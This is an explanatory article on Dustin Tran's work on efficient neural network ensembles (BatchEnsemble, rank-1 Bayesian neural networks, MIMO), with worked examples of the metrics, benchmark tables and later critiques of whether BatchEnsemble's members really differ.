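# Dustin Tran's work on efficient ensembles: BatchEnsemble, rank-1 Bayesian neural networks and MIMO

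## Why look for a cheaper ensemble, and how is one judged?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of predictors whose outputs for the same input are averaged into one prediction. In a deep ensemble, the predictors, or members, are neural networks of the same design. Each starts from its own random weights and trains separately, and the ensemble averages the probabilities they output. This average is usually more accurate than a single network's prediction, and its confidence is a better guide to whether it is right. But four networks take about four times as much memory to store as one, and about four times as much computation to train and run.

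Around 2020, three papers from Google sought most of this benefit with little more computation and memory than one network needs. *BatchEnsemble* (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020) lets the members share one set of weights and gives each member its own small adjustment. *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors* (Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) replaces those fixed adjustments with probability distributions. *Training Independent Subnetworks for Robust Prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) introduces MIMO (multi-input multi-output), which trains several predictors inside one network and obtains all their predictions in one run. Dustin Tran, then at Google, is the only author on all three papers. Yeming Wen is the first author of BatchEnsemble, and Tran is the second of three. Michael Dusenberry and Ghassen Jerfel share first authorship of the rank-1 paper,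 and Marton Havasi is the first author of the MIMO paper. Tran is last of eight on both, the position machine-learning authors usually give to a senior researcher.

### Why averaging helps

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them after each small random batch of examples. Many different settings of a large network's weights fit the training data about equally well, so two runs with different random seeds end with different weights. The two networks have similar error rates but do not make all the same errors, and Wen and colleagues build on this difference. When one member of an ensemble is confidently wrong, the others may not be, and averaging their predictions then brings the result closer to the correct answer.

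Part of the gain is plain arithmetic. Suppose one member gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. A standard way to score a probability is to take minus its natural logarithm, which is near zero for a probability near one and grows without limit as the probability shrinks. The two members score 0.105 and 1.204, or 0.655 on average. Their averaged probability, 0.6, scores 0.511, which is better. Jensen's inequality guarantees that the averaged probability never does worse than the members do on average:

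$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m\Big)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(-\log p_m\big)$$

Here $M$ is the number of members and $p_m$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct answer. The two sides are equal only when every member gives the same probability, so combining members that never differ gains nothing. The inequality shows only that an ensemble does at least as well as its members do on average. Wen and colleagues, citing older work, make the stronger claim that it does at least as well as each member, but in the example the first member alone, at 0.105, beats the pair. Beating the average is still useful because nobody knows beforehand which member will do best on a given input.

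In practice the errors overlap a good deal. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, a strong network gets about 4% of the test images wrong. If three such networks erred independently, two or more would be wrong on only about 0.5% of the images. In tests by Havasi and colleagues, an actual ensemble of four was wrong on 3.4%. Some photographs are hard to classify, and networks that learned from the same examples tend to fail on the same ones.

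The larger benefit of an ensemble is that it can signal uncertainty. Suppose networks trained only on animals receive a picture of a truck. Their training didn't determine the output for such a picture, so one may output "cat" at 95% and another "frog" at 95%. The average puts each near one half, and a user can see that the prediction is unreliable. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty because it comes from what the model hasn't learned. It differs from the ambiguity of a blurred picture, which more training wouldn't remove. Havasi and colleagues give medicine as an example of where this matters. If a system refers only uncertain cases to a physician, no physician will review a misdiagnosis made with high confidence.

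Wen and colleagues tested both parts of this explanation. They gave networks trained on CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100, a related benchmark with different classes. The single network was overconfident, while the ensemble spread its probabilities more widely. They also trained on smaller and smaller portions of CIFAR-10, which increases the uncertainty that comes from limited data. The ensemble helped more when there was less data. Using four networks instead of one raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% with the full training set, and from 69.4% to 76.8% with a tenth of it.

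The case for using ensembles to estimate uncertainty goes back to *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Many researchers had already averaged networks to raise accuracy. As far as they knew, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were the first to study such averages as a source of uncertainty estimates and to compare them with the leading approximate Bayesian methods. They trained each network with a proper scoring rule, such as negative log-likelihood, and then averaged the predictions of several networks. A proper scoring rule is a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. They also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs slightly altered to mislead it.

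### The bill

A deep ensemble's parameter count, prediction time and training computation all grow in proportion to the number of members. The networks that the later two Google papers used for CIFAR have 36.5 million parameters each, so four of them have 146 million. A prediction needs one forward pass (one run of the input through a network) for every member. On one core of a Google TPUv2 chip, Havasi and colleagues timed a single network at 0.632 milliseconds per image and four at 2.536. Training one CIFAR network took 200 passes through the training set, so training four takes 800. Spreading the members over several machines shortens the wait but adds the expense of those machines.

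Earlier methods had also tried to reduce the computation or memory that ensembles need. Distillation trains one network to imitate an ensemble, which reduces the computation needed for prediction but still requires training the whole ensemble first. Snapshot ensembles collect their members at different points in a single training run, which saves training time but doesn't reduce storage or the computation needed for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units in one network and averages the predictions over several random choices. It needs almost no extra memory, but in Dusenberry and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it improved neither accuracy nor the quality of the probabilities over an ordinary network.

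A Bayesian neural network (BNN) offers a different way to estimate uncertainty. It keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. It starts from a prior, a distribution chosen before seeing any data, and updates it on the training examples. To predict, one draws several sets of weights from the updated distribution and averages their predictions, so a BNN is in effect an ensemble grounded in probability theory. The exact update is intractable for a large network, so practical methods approximate it.

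Dusenberry and colleagues described two problems that BNNs had as of 2020. BNNs tended to underfit, learning even the ordinary task less well than a plain network, and they were big. The simplest common version stores a mean and a variance for every weight, which doubles the parameter count. Dusenberry and colleagues trained such a BNN with 73 million parameters. Despite an extensive search over settings, it reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 96.0% for a plain network half its size, and 77.3% against 79.8% on CIFAR-100. The researchers suspected that the causes were noise from sampling weights during training and priors on every weight that constrained the network too much.

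Other BNN methods did better but used more resources. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes, Dusenberry and colleagues quote an earlier result of 77.5% accuracy from a method that keeps 30 sampled copies of the weights. Averaging four ordinary, separately trained networks also gives 77.5%. One explanation published at the time was that a typical approximate BNN explores the area around a single solution, whereas separate training runs find several solutions far apart. If so, the two kinds of variety could complement each other, and the rank-1 paper tries to combine them.

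### Quality against size

In *Uncertainty modeling from 50M to 1B*, an undated set of slides, Tran described the aim as tracing a frontier that plots the quality of uncertainty and robustness against the number of parameters, from a hundred thousand to ten billion. The slides treat an ensemble as one giant model and judge it by how much quality it gets for its size. They present BatchEnsemble and the rank-1 BNN as ways to move the frontier, and their closing advice is to "understand progress relative to scale."

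This seems the right way to judge an ensemble, because almost any method improves with four times the parameters, and so does an ordinary network made bigger. But it doesn't account for time. A method can avoid nearly all the extra parameters and still need a forward pass for every member. MIMO was designed to reduce that computation.

The papers measure quality mostly with three metrics. Accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model's most probable class is correct, regardless of how confident the model is.

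Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the minus-logarithm score from above, averaged over the test set:

$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n)$$

where $p(y_n\mid x_n)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer $y_n$ for input $x_n$. Take two images. If the model gives the correct class 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other, the scores are 0.105 and 0.693, and the NLL is 0.399. Lower is better. If the second probability had been 0.01, its score would have been 4.605 and the NLL 2.355, so a few confident mistakes can ruin the average.

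Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\big|$$

Suppose a model makes 200 test predictions. It makes 100 at 90% confidence and gets 80 right, so the gap in that bin is 0.10. It makes the other 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, so the gap in that bin is zero and the ECE is 0.05. Lower is again better, but a low ECE does not prove that a model is good. With ten equally common classes, a model that assigns each class a 10% probability on every image has an ECE of zero but is useless, so ECE is informative only alongside accuracy or NLL.

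These measures all use test images that resemble the training images. To measure robustness, the papers add corrupted test sets, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built in 2019. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet's test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and frost, each at five intensities. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are the equivalents for the smaller benchmarks. The models never train on the corrupted images, and the usual score is an average over all kinds and intensities.

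### The scores to beat

The rank-1 and MIMO papers both use Wide ResNet-28-10, an image network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, as their baseline for CIFAR. For ImageNet, both use the 50-layer ResNet-50. The original BatchEnsemble paper ran its CIFAR tests on a different network, a widened ResNet-32, so its figures are not directly comparable with these. The scores below come from Havasi and colleagues; those of Dusenberry and colleagues differ by at most 0.001.

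| Benchmark | Predictor | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One network | 96.0% | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 | Four networks | 96.6% | 0.114 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | Thin ensemble of four | 96.3% | 0.115 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | One network | 79.8% | 0.875 | 0.086 |
| CIFAR-100 | Four networks | 82.7% | 0.666 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100 | Thin ensemble of four | 81.5% | 0.694 | 0.017 |
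| ImageNet | One network | 76.1% | 0.943 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet | Four networks | 77.5% | 0.877 | 0.031 |

On CIFAR, the full ensemble improves the predicted probabilities far more than the accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy by 0.6 points but cuts NLL by more than a quarter and ECE by more than half. Both the single network and the ensemble do worse on corrupted images, but the ensemble still improves the probabilities more than the accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C, the single network has an accuracy of 76.1% and an ECE of 0.153, compared with 77.9% and 0.087 for the ensemble. On ImageNet-C, the ensemble is 1.6 points more accurate than one network and halves the ECE, from 0.105 to 0.051.

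A larger single network can match an ensemble's accuracy but is less well calibrated. When Havasi and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a ResNet-50, the wider network reached 77.9% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly above the ensemble of four, and took less time per image. But its ECE was 0.072, nearly twice that of the ordinary network.

The thin ensemble consists of four networks with half the usual width. Halving the width halves both the inputs and the outputs of a typical layer, so each network has about a quarter of the weights. Together the four have 36.68 million parameters, against 36.5 million for one full-width network. The thin ensemble gets nearly all of the full ensemble's improvement in NLL on CIFAR-10 and most of it on CIFAR-100, and it has the lowest ECE in the table on both. On CIFAR-100-C it beats the full ensemble on NLL (2.19 against 2.27) and ECE (0.111 against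 0.138), though not on accuracy. It takes 0.823 milliseconds per image, about 30% more than one network. It needs no new method, because the narrower networks can be trained in the usual way.

So beating a single network is weak evidence for an efficient ensemble, at least on CIFAR. Wen and colleagues made a comparison of this sort, replacing one ResNet-32 with four ResNet-14s. Those networks were shallower instead of narrower, and they did less well. Their ensemble reached 95.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 79.1% on CIFAR-100, less than a point above the single network and below BatchEnsemble. Wen and colleagues reported only accuracy for it. None of the three papers reports a thin ensemble on ImageNet.

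## How does BatchEnsemble work, and do its members really differ?

In each layer of a BatchEnsemble network, the members share one weight matrix, $W$, and each member's own adjustment to it consists of two short vectors, $r$ and $s$. The vector $r$ has one number for each input of the layer, and $s$ has one for each output. Training adjusts the shared matrix and the vectors together. Each member then uses the weights

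$$W \circ (r s^\top)$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The outer product $r s^\top$ is a matrix as large as $W$, with $r_j s_k$ in row $j$ and column $k$. All its rows are multiples of the same vector $s$, which makes it a rank-1 matrix. A member can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse whole rows and columns of $W$, but it can't adjust one weight and leave its neighbours alone.

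### One multiplication for all the members

The computer never has to build these separate matrices. For an input $x$, a member's output number $k$ is

$$\sum_j W_{jk}\, r_j s_k\, x_j \;=\; s_k \sum_j W_{jk}\,(r_j x_j)$$

because $s_k$ is the same in every term and can move outside the sum. So the member's whole output is $(W^\top (x \circ r)) \circ s$: scale the inputs by $r$, multiply by the shared matrix, and scale the outputs by $s$.

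Take $r = (1,-1)$, $s = (2,1)$ and $x = (1,1)$. Building the member's matrix gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{bmatrix}\circ\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\-2&-1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2&2\\-6&-4\end{bmatrix}$$

and since both inputs are 1, the outputs are the column sums, $(-4,-2)$. The shortcut scales the inputs to $(1,-1)$, multiplies by the shared matrix to get $(-2,-2)$, and scales that by $s$ to reach $(-4,-2)$ again. A second member whose $r$ and $s$ contain only ones would output $(4,6)$ for the same input. Many networks then set negative values to zero, so the first member would pass on $(0,0)$ and the second $(4,6)$. Members that share a matrix can still compute very different things.

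Networks process examples in batches, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$. BatchEnsemble stacks the members' vectors in the same way, in matrices $R$ and $S$, so that each row of $X$ meets the $r$ and $s$ of its own member:

$$Y = \phi\big(((X \circ R)\,W) \circ S\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the layer's activation function, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In training, Wen and colleagues split each batch evenly among the members, so with 128 images and four members, each member received 32. For prediction, they repeated the batch four times, once per member, and averaged the four predictions for each image.

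BatchEnsemble uses much less memory than an ensemble of separate networks. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Four members add four pairs of vectors, or 4,096 numbers, whereas three more full matrices would add 786,432. For a ResNet-32 with four members, Wen and colleagues put the overhead at 10% more parameters, compared with 300% for separate networks.

The saving in time is much less certain. Wen and colleagues reported that four members predicted three times as fast as four separate networks. But repeating the batch four times sends four times as many rows through the matrix multiplication, so BatchEnsemble does about as much arithmetic as four networks. It is faster only when the chip would otherwise be partly idle and can process the larger batch in little extra time. Havasi and colleagues found no gain on their TPU core, where BatchEnsemble took 2.552 milliseconds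 per image and four separate networks took 2.536.

### The results of 2020

On CIFAR, Wen and colleagues compared a four-member BatchEnsemble with a single network of the same size, Monte Carlo dropout, and four separately trained networks.

| Measure | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 95.31% | 95.72% | 95.94% | 96.30% |
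| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 78.32% | 78.89% | 80.32% | 81.02% |
| CIFAR-10 ECE | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-100 ECE | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.068 |

BatchEnsemble achieved roughly two thirds of the full ensemble's gain in accuracy on CIFAR-10 and three quarters on CIFAR-100. Its calibration nearly matched the full ensemble's on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it achieved only about a sixth of the full ensemble's improvement in expected calibration error (ECE).

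The comparison with one network isn't quite even, because BatchEnsemble trained for 375 passes through the data and the single network for 250. Wen and colleagues trained it longer because each member saw only a quarter of every batch. Four separate networks would still have needed 1,000 passes in total. Monte Carlo dropout also trained for 375 passes, so BatchEnsemble's lead over dropout doesn't come from longer training.

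On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, BatchEnsemble and dropout were about equally accurate, but BatchEnsemble was better calibrated on average as the corruption grew more severe. Combining them improved both accuracy and calibration and came close to the full ensemble. Wen and colleagues also tested contextual bandits, tasks in which a program repeatedly chooses an option and learns only that option's reward. The program needs good uncertainty estimates to decide when to explore. BatchEnsemble with eight members had the lowest average loss relative to random choice, at 34.0%, compared with 34.6% for four separate networks and 36.7% for dropout. Results varied so much between runs that BatchEnsemble and the full ensemble were effectively tied.

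BatchEnsemble did less well on ImageNet. In the later Google tests, it was slightly more accurate than a single ResNet-50 but worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.053 against 0.039, even though the method was meant to make confidence more trustworthy.

Wen and colleagues also applied BatchEnsemble to lifelong learning, in which a network learns a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. They assigned one member to each task and trained the shared matrix on the first task only. For each later task, they trained only the new member's vectors and a final classifier. Performance on earlier tasks can't drop, because nothing they depend on changes. The method handled 100 successive tasks made from ImageNet with 20% more parameters than one network, but later tasks can reuse only what the shared matrix learned from the first.

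The other use was machine translation. Using four members in the attention layers of a large Transformer lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average NLL per word piece) from 4.30 to 4.26 for English to German and from 2.76 to 2.74 for English to French. For English to German, Wen and colleagues also measured the BLEU score, which compares a translation with human reference translations, and found no improvement.

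### One model or several?

Wen and colleagues measured directly how much the members differ. On CIFAR-10, they counted the test images on which two members chose different classes, relative to the error rate. With the full training set, BatchEnsemble's members disagreed more than dropout's but less than separate networks did. With half the data or less, they disagreed about as much as separate networks. With a tenth of the data, accuracy was also almost identical, at 76.75% against 76.77%.

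Their explanation was that a network with little training data stays close to its starting weights, so members that start out different remain different. They started every $r$ and $s$ as a random vector of plus and minus ones, which gives each member its own pattern of sign flips in the weights.

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues reached a much harsher conclusion in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 75 passes over the training data, with four members per ensemble and five random seeds. They measured how far members differ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability, and the divergence is zero when all members make the same prediction. If one member gives two classes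 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the averaged prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.693, each member's own entropy is 0.325, and the divergence is 0.368.

| Measure | One network | Monte Carlo dropout | BatchEnsemble | Four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.6% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| NLL | 0.237 | 0.210 | 0.230 | 0.152 |
| ECE | 0.034 | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.007 |
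| Divergence | – | 0.022 | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Accuracy, severe corruption | 55.8% | 57.8% | 54.7% | 57.5% |
| ECE, severe corruption | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| Divergence, severe corruption | – | 0.088 | 0.008 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble is close to the single network in every row, and its members diverge about a twentieth as much as separate networks do. On photographs of house numbers, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10, the divergence was also much smaller for BatchEnsemble (0.010) than for the full ensemble (0.277). Disagreement would be most useful on unfamiliar images like these.

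BatchEnsemble saved little training time when Zamyatin and colleagues showed every image to every member. It took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for four networks and 15 for one. It did save memory, using 11.22 million parameters instead of the four networks' 44.71 million.

They then trained small three-layer networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. BatchEnsemble's members almost never chose different classes, even for corrupted digits or pictures of clothing. Their weights were also nearly identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights are proportional and about 0 when they are unrelated.)

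### Is the rank-1 form to blame?

Zamyatin and colleagues give a short proof that the weights BatchEnsemble can reach have measure zero among those open to a deep ensemble, just as a line on a page has no area. Dividing one BatchEnsemble member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, must give a rank-1 matrix, and for most pairs of matrices it doesn't. In a 512 by 512 layer with four members, BatchEnsemble has 266,240 adjustable numbers, while four free matrices have 1,048,576.

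The proof is correct, but it shows little about how much the members' predictions differ. If two otherwise free networks must have one weight in common, the possible pairs already have measure zero, yet the two networks' predictions can still differ on every input. The two members in the worked example share their whole matrix and give $(0,0)$ and $(4,6)$ for the same input. Whether members end up alike depends on how training sets the parameters they don't share, and only experiments can show that.

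Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments have limits. They attribute the different results largely to Wen and colleagues' use of wider and deeper networks, trained for 250 to 375 passes over the data. They suspect that much of the gain reported in 2020 came from larger networks rather than ensembling, but the single network that BatchEnsemble beat in 2020 was just as large. They also write that the 2020 paper doesn't analyze how members' predictions differ, but its appendix does, using the disagreement count described above.

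The starting values may matter more. According to their appendix, Zamyatin and colleagues drew the entries of $r$ and $s$ from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. They describe this as following the original implementation, but the 2020 paper describes random signs. The two choices start the members in very different places. With random signs, the weights of two members begin with a cosine similarity of about 0. With normal draws of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value in a large layer is about

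$$\frac{1}{(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

which is 0.64 for $\sigma = 0.5$. So these members already had a good deal in common before training, and on MNIST training seems to have drawn them closer still. Zamyatin and colleagues report no run with random signs, so their results can't separate a weakness of the rank-1 form from a weakness of the starting point.

In image networks, BatchEnsemble normally rescales whole channels, the separate maps of features that pass between layers. The researchers also tried giving the members more freedom with a variant that adjusted the filters themselves. On CIFAR-10, this raised the divergence between members from 0.002 to 0.010 and recognised unfamiliar images better, but accuracy fell to 93.1%.

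Hofman, Damke and colleagues (November 2026) published a larger comparison in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty methods with a benchmark of more than 20 of them. They gave BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble ten members each. The selective prediction test discards the most uncertain predictions step by step and averages the accuracy of those that remain. The tests with unfamiliar images measure the chance that an unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

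| Test | One network | BatchEnsemble | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, selective prediction | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10, similar unfamiliar images | 0.872 | 0.875 | 0.901 |
| CIFAR-10, very different images | 0.912 | 0.905 | 0.928 |
| ImageNet, selective prediction | 0.927 | 0.912 | 0.935 |
| ImageNet, similar unfamiliar images | 0.777 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| ImageNet, very different images | 0.779 | 0.761 | 0.820 |

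On CIFAR-10, BatchEnsemble again did about as well as a single network, and on ImageNet it did worse. It did better in active learning, where a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 82.1% accuracy over the rounds, compared with 79.4% for a single network trained on randomly chosen examples and 84.3% for the deep ensemble.

Hofman and colleagues also tried an uncertainty score that is zero whenever all members choose the same class. With this score, BatchEnsemble's result on the hardest set of unfamiliar images for ImageNet fell from 0.684 to 0.520, close to chance, while the deep ensemble's fell only from 0.717 to 0.663. They list BatchEnsemble among the methods whose members rarely disagree.

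The members also started out similar on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues began with pretrained weights and drew $r$ and $s$ with a standard deviation of only 0.1, which puts the starting similarity at about 0.98. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the members of their deep ensemble also started from the same pretrained weights, differed only through the randomness of training, and still ended up more useful together than BatchEnsemble's members.

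### Weak members that work well together

The best evidence that BatchEnsemble's members can differ usefully comes from tables of data, such as customer records or weather measurements. Gorishniy, Kotelnikov and Babenko (*TabM*, 2024) built a model from 32 members, each a multilayer perceptron (a stack of fully connected layers), and tested it on 46 datasets. They developed the design in steps, so readers can see which changes helped.

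They began with 32 separately trained networks. Training them side by side, and stopping when their average was best rather than when each network was best, improved the results significantly. Replacing the separate weights with ordinary BatchEnsemble, including its random signs, improved the results again. The constraint that Zamyatin and colleagues blame for BatchEnsemble's failure helped here, apparently because sharing weights kept the model from fitting noise in the training data.

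Most of the vectors were unnecessary. Removing only the first layer's $r$, which rescales the raw inputs differently for each member, made the model worse. Keeping that vector and removing all the other member-specific vectors in the shared layers made it slightly better than ordinary BatchEnsemble. The final version, TabM, performed best. It keeps all the vectors but starts every $r$ and $s$ after the first $r$ at exactly 1, so the members initially differ only in how they scale the inputs and in their separate output layers. Training can then add further differences.

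Gorishniy and colleagues then found that the members overfitted individually, and that even the best of the 32 was no better than an ordinary perceptron. Their average generalised much better, which couldn't happen if they all made the same predictions.

So the rank-1 form does not force members to be copies of one another. They were nearly copies in the 2026 image tests, but their starting values made them similar from the outset, and nobody has yet shown whether random signs would have made them differ more. TabM's success is also in predictive accuracy. Gorishniy and colleagues left its uncertainty estimates and its response to unfamiliar data for future work, and these are the same areas in which Zamyatin and colleagues found no benefit.

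TabM still predicts well, though it no longer leads. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a continually updated benchmark of 51 datasets and found that TabM and similar networks matched or beat gradient-boosted decision trees, long the standard choice for tables. The benchmark rates methods by Elo, based on head-to-head comparisons as in chess. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) gives ratings for October 2026 of 1501 for TabM and 1468 for CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method. Both are well below the 1729 of TabPFN-3, a newer foundation model that learns from many tables in advance and needs no training on a new one.

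*TabAbax* (2026) includes a November ranking of 99 methods that gives TabM a score of 1422 and the leading foundation model 1957. The gap is much smaller on a newer benchmark with additional datasets. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports scores there of 1169 for TabM and 1205 for the foundation model TabICLv2, a difference within the margins of error.

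## What does a rank-1 Bayesian network add?

A BatchEnsemble member has one fixed pair of vectors, $r$ and $s$. In a rank-1 Bayesian neural network (BNN), it has a probability distribution over such pairs, and each prediction uses a fresh draw. The shared matrix $W$ keeps one ordinary value per weight. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the randomness therefore comes from 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144. Dusenberry and colleagues hoped that this would remedy both the size of earlier BNNs and their tendency to underfit. (They use the letters the other way round, with $r$ for outputs and $s$ for inputs. Here $r$ still scales the inputs.)

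BatchEnsemble's shortcut still works, so each image in a batch can have its own draw of $r$ and $s$ without the computer building a separate matrix.

### What training optimises

Variational inference approximates the updated distribution, or posterior, over $r$ and $s$ with simpler distributions, $q(r)$ and $q(s)$, whose centres and spreads training can adjust. With $N$ training examples and a batch of $B$, the loss is

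$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{N}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{E}_{q(r)q(s)}\big[\log p(y_b\mid x_b,W,r,s)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(r)\,\|\,p(r)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big)-\log p(W)$$

The first term measures how badly the network predicts the batch, averaged over draws of $r$ and $s$ and scaled up to the whole training set. Minimizing this term alone would shrink both distributions to single points, because the best single setting of $r$ and $s$ always does at least as well as an average over settings.

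The two KL terms (Kullback–Leibler divergences) counteract this by penalising distance from the priors, $p(r)$ and $p(s)$. On CIFAR, the normal priors had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If $q$ is a single normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty for each entry of a vector is

$$\ln\frac{0.1}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-1)^2}{0.02}-\frac{1}{2}$$

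This penalty is zero when $q$ equals the prior. Narrowing $\sigma$ to 0.001 raises it to 4.1, and moving $\mu$ to 1.5 instead raises it to 12.5. An entry can become nearly certain, or move far from 1, only if the predictions improve enough to offset the penalty.

The last term gives $W$ a normal prior centred on zero. This amounts to the usual penalty on large weights.

Each $q$ is a mixture, and each of its components acts as one ensemble member with its own centre and spread. If every component shrinks to a single point, the first term becomes the average loss of a few fixed pairs of vectors. This is the BatchEnsemble loss, which has no KL terms. The rank-1 BNN adds a spread around each point, which covers nearby values that work about equally well.

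### Which design choices helped?

Dusenberry and colleagues tested most of their choices on CIFAR-10. They tried distributions on $r$ alone, on $s$ alone and on both. All three had similar accuracy on ordinary test images, but distributions on both vectors gave the best accuracy, NLL and ECE on corrupted images. Priors that allowed negative values gave better NLL and ECE on ordinary images than priors restricted to positive values.

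The researchers next had to choose a shape for the distributions. A Cauchy distribution resembles the normal, or Gaussian, bell curve but has much heavier tails. A Cauchy draw lands more than five scale units from the centre about one time in eight, whereas a normal draw lands more than five standard deviations away less than once in a million. The researchers expected these occasional large values to spread the network's internal signals more widely during training, so that the signals from unfamiliar inputs would differ less from those it was trained on.

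They also varied the number of components from one to sixteen. All the metrics improved up to eight components and worsened at sixteen. They suspected that limited memory caused the decline. Each image passes through every component, so with a fixed total batch size, using more components leaves room for fewer different images. The main experiments use four components.

The choice of likelihood gave a less expected result. Training can score the components' averaged prediction, or it can score each component separately and average the scores. By Jensen's inequality, the first option gives a tighter bound on the quantity that variational inference tries to optimise, which would seem to favour it. But it also makes the components depend on one another during training. If $p_k$ is the probability that component $k$ gives to the correct answer and $\theta_k$ stands for its own parameters, then

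$$\nabla_{\theta_k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_j p_j\Big)=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_{\theta_k}\log p_k$$

whereas averaging separate scores gives every component the same factor, $1/K$. Suppose two components give the correct answer 0.9 and 0.3. The tighter bound weights their updates 0.75 and 0.25, so the weaker component learns less from an example that the other already handles. Averaging the scores weights them equally.

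Both options reached similar training scores, but the ensemble and its individual components generalised better when the separate scores were averaged. Dusenberry and colleagues conjecture that this looser bound is easier to optimise and lets the components find more distinct solutions. Deep ensembles train in the same way, since each network has its own loss.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the components chose different classes more often than BatchEnsemble's members did, relative to their error rate, at the same or better accuracy. The published settings are also relevant to the dispute over starting values. On the image benchmarks, the components' centres seem to have been drawn initially from a normal distribution centred on 1, instead of being set to random signs. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.5, the value that Zamyatin and colleagues later used for BatchEnsemble. So starting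 this way doesn't rule out useful disagreement, at least when each component also has a spread.

### How much can two random vectors express?

Limiting the randomness to two vectors might seem to exclude most of the ways in which weights can vary. Dusenberry and colleagues answer with a theorem about fully connected networks. It starts at a local minimum, $W_*$, of a score summed over the dataset, and compares two kinds of small random change. One multiplies the layer's inputs by a random $r$ with mean 1 and covariance $\Sigma$. The other changes the whole matrix at random, on the assumption that

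$$\mathbb{E}\big[(W-W_*)_{jk}\,(W-W_*)_{lm}\big]=(W_*)_{jk}\,\Sigma_{jl}\,(W_*)_{lm}$$

Here $j$ and $l$ index the inputs, and $k$ and $m$ the outputs. The covariance of two weights is proportional to their sizes and to the covariance of the multipliers on their inputs. Under this assumption, the two kinds of change have the same expected effect on the score, to second order.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption. Multiplying input $j$ by $r_j$ changes the weight $(W_*)_{jk}$ by $(W_*)_{jk}(r_j-1)$, and these changes have exactly the covariance in the formula. So the theorem shows that rank-1 noise can replace full-matrix noise with the same covariance. It doesn't cover the ordinary BNN, which varies every weight independently, because the assumption requires all the nonzero weights on a varying input to change together. The theorem also concerns a single minimum, so it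 can't show how well several components cover different solutions.

### The scores

Dusenberry and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art likelihood, accuracy and calibration on both ordinary and corrupted images. These are their scores, averaged over ten runs:

| Benchmark | Version | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Accuracy, corrupted | NLL, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gaussian | 77.3% | 0.886 | 0.017 | 42.9% | 2.95 | 0.054 |
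| ImageNet | Cauchy | 77.2% | 0.897 | 0.019 | 42.5% | 2.98 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 96.3% | 0.128 | 0.008 | 76.7% | 0.84 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cauchy | 96.5% | 0.120 | 0.009 | 80.5% | 0.74 | 0.090 |
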